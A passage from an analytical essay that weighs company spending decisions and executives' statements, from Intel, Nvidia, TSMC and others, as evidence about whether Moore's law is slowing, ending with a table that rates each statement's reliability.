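Intel's 7-nanometre process also shows that investing in a process doesn't guarantee it will be ready on time. In October 2019 Intel said it had begun adding capacity for the process, and in November its finance chief told Barron's that it was bringing forward the spending. The delay came eight months later. The spending suggests that Intel's executives sincerely expected to need the factories, but building them could not make the process ready. Because factories take years to build, a company has to commit much of the money before it knows whether the process works.

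A rise in total capital spending is even less specific. A foundry may spend more because it is confident in its next process, because customers want more of the current one, or because equipment has become more expensive. By Bajarin's estimates of factory costs, a foundry moving from N5 to N2 could spend 80% more without adding any wafer capacity.

Nvidia's $279 billion of commitments to suppliers are strong evidence that Huang expected people to keep buying AI processors, but he would have had the same reason to make those commitments whether or not transistors were getting cheaper.

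The most discussed equipment decision is TSMC's plan to do without High-NA lithography machines through 2029. *TSMC Maps Out A13 "1.3nm" & A12 "1.2nm" Nodes For 2029* (Mujtaba, 2026) attributes the decision to cost, at a time when TSMC needs money for new factories to meet demand for AI chips. TSMC's Kevin Zhang gave a different reason, saying that the company would use the machines once they offered a "meaningful, measurable benefit" and that A14 achieved substantial gains without them.

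These explanations are compatible, since a company judges a benefit against its price, but they have different implications for Moore's law. If existing machines are good enough, the decision is mildly encouraging, because TSMC still has an unused way to print finer lines. If High-NA machines would make each transistor more expensive, the decision is discouraging for anyone who cares about cost. TSMC might also prefer to let others find the faults in a new machine.

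TSMC's decision to avoid High-NA machines is therefore weak evidence about future density growth. Suppose, for illustration, that TSMC would avoid them with probability 0.8 if density growth were about to slow further, and 0.7 if it were going to keep its present pace. The likelihood ratio is then 1.14, which raises a 50% probability of a further slowdown to only 53%. Intel had access to much of the same research and adopted the machines earlier, but it had more reason to take the risk because it was trying to regain its lead.

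Nvidia and AMD sent a much better signal when they skipped the 20-nanometre process for graphics chips, because they gave up density that a competitor might have used against them. Outsiders could also see this from the products.

### Rating the cases

The ratings below are judgements. "Incentive" is the speaker's reason to distort the truth, and the last column assumes that the forecaster already knows the data that was public when the speaker made the claim.

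| Statement | Access | Incentive | Precision | Can outsiders check it? | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2022: Moore's law is dead | Good for about three years ahead | Strong, to justify prices | Low | Partly, from wafer prices | Small |
| Huang, 2026: it grows 25% a year | Good for about three years ahead | Strong, to credit Nvidia's designs | Medium, measure not stated | Yes, from transistor counts | Small |
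| Papermaster, 2022: new transistors for six to eight years | Good for about three years ahead | Mixed | Medium | Yes, but slowly | Small |
| Krzanich, 2015: 10-nanometre products in 2017 | Complete | Strong, to reassure investors | High | Only after the date | Moderate |
| Mistry, 2017: 100.8 million transistors per mm² | Complete | Strong, to win back prestige | Very high | Yes, from finished chips | Large for density, small for timing |
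| Smith, 2017: transistors keep getting cheaper | Complete | Strong, to reassure investors | Low | No | Very small |
| Or-Bach, 2014: costs stopped falling at 28 nanometres | Public data only | Strong, to promote his own technology | Medium | Partly, from wafer prices | Very small |
| Shah, 2023: costs flat since 28 nanometres | Possibly Google's wafer quotes | Mild | Medium, no source given | Partly, from wafer prices | Small |
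| TSMC, 2022: N3E memory cell no smaller than N5's | Complete | Against its own interest | Very high | Yes, from finished chips | Very large |
| TSMC, 2025: A14 logic over 20% denser | Complete, but three years early | Moderate, since customers can test it | High | Yes, from 2028 | Large |
| Zhang: present pace continues beyond A14 | Complete, but for unfinished research | Strong, to keep customers | Low | Not until the 2030s | Very small |
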